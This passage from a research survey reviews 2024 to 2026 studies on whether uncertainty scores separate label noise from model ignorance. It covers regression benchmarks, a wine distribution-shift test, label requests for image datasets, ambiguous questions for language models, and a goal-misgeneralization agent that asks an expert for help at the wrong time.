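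### Whether uncertainty scores separate the three cases

Testing uncertainty scores properly requires knowing how uncertain each label really is. *A Ground-Truth Framework for Uncertainty Disentanglement with Posterior Risk* (Wizgall, Tirpitz and colleagues, 2026) takes the inputs of 13 real datasets and generates artificial targets from a known distribution over functions. It then calculates the correct uncertainty for each input and compares it with the scores of 17 methods.

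The rank correlation between the methods' estimates and the correct values ranged from 0.16 to 0.69 for ignorance and from 0.42 to 0.86 for noise. All the methods followed the spread of the plausible functions more closely than they followed the predictor's expected excess error, which also includes its bias. A model that is too simple can therefore look certain when it is wrong, as in the brightness example.

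In an experiment resembling the tank test, they trained the methods on white wines and checked whether red wines received higher ignorance scores. Most red wines are far from the white ones in chemical composition, and the best methods ranked a red wine above a white one 98% of the time. They then compared only red and white wines at the same distance from the training data, so that the red ones differed mainly in how their features were combined. The two methods that had been most accurate in the main test reached only 53% and 55%, where 50% is chance. An ensemble of neural networks did best, with 67%. A classifier trained to tell the wines apart reached 95%, so the features contained enough information to distinguish them. These experiments covered only regression, but they suggest that success at detecting unfamiliar inputs may largely reflect distance from the training data.

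A score that measured a classifier's ignorance perfectly could still be a poor rule for requesting labels. *Evaluating Epistemic Uncertainty* (Paplhám, Waegeman and colleagues, 2026) used image datasets with several human labels per image to estimate the reducible error, which is how much worse a network does on an image than the best possible predictor. On one group of datasets, requesting labels where this error was largest did about as well as random requests or worse. Requests based on simpler scores, such as the entropy of the prediction, generally did better. A label's value depends on how much it improves the classifier on other inputs, so an open label on a very rare input may not be worth requesting if only average accuracy matters, though it could matter a great deal in the safety-critical settings that Taylor and colleagues had in mind.

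Paplhám and colleagues also found that existing data can rarely be used to test whether a method separates noise from ignorance. On one standard image dataset, noise and ignorance had a correlation of 0.87, because the images people disagree about are also the ones networks get wrong. The scores can also get worse as a network grows. *Rethinking Uncertainty Quantification and Entanglement in Image Segmentation* (2026) notes that the network's measured ignorance can vanish, so that its total uncertainty increasingly reflects only noise.

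In research on language models, "ambiguous" questions are those with several valid answers or interpretations. This is closer to label noise than to inductive ambiguity, but such questions test whether the scores can distinguish the two. *The Illusion of Certainty* (Tomov, Fuchsgruber et al., 2025) found that uncertainty estimates worked well on questions with a single answer but were nearly random on ambiguous ones. In *Why Don't You Know?* (2026), underspecified questions received lower uncertainty scores than questions the models answered wrongly. A model may consistently answer under one interpretation, which makes it look certain. Asking the models directly how sure they were worked better for some of them. *The Role of Ambiguity in Error Prediction via Uncertainty Quantification* (2026) reports that even combinations of scores don't distinguish noise from lack of knowledge, and that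 a separate classifier trained to recognize ambiguous questions helps predict errors.

None of these methods can help if the network has discarded the relevant feature. Trinh, Nguyen and colleagues (2024), in *Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor*, trained an agent on a video game in which a coin always lay at the far right of the level. In the test levels, the coin could be anywhere, and the agent could ask an expert for its next move. An agent that asked when uncertain about its actions usually did so at the right-hand wall, after passing the coin. Asking at random times worked significantly better.

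The researchers then trained two helper policies on the test levels to decide when to ask. The one that saw the images asked 11.4% of the time when the coin was present and never when it was absent. The other saw only the agent's internal features, and it asked less often with the coin present (6.1%) than without it (13.4%). The agent's features apparently didn't represent the coin, so this policy was like a tank classifier that sees only brightness.
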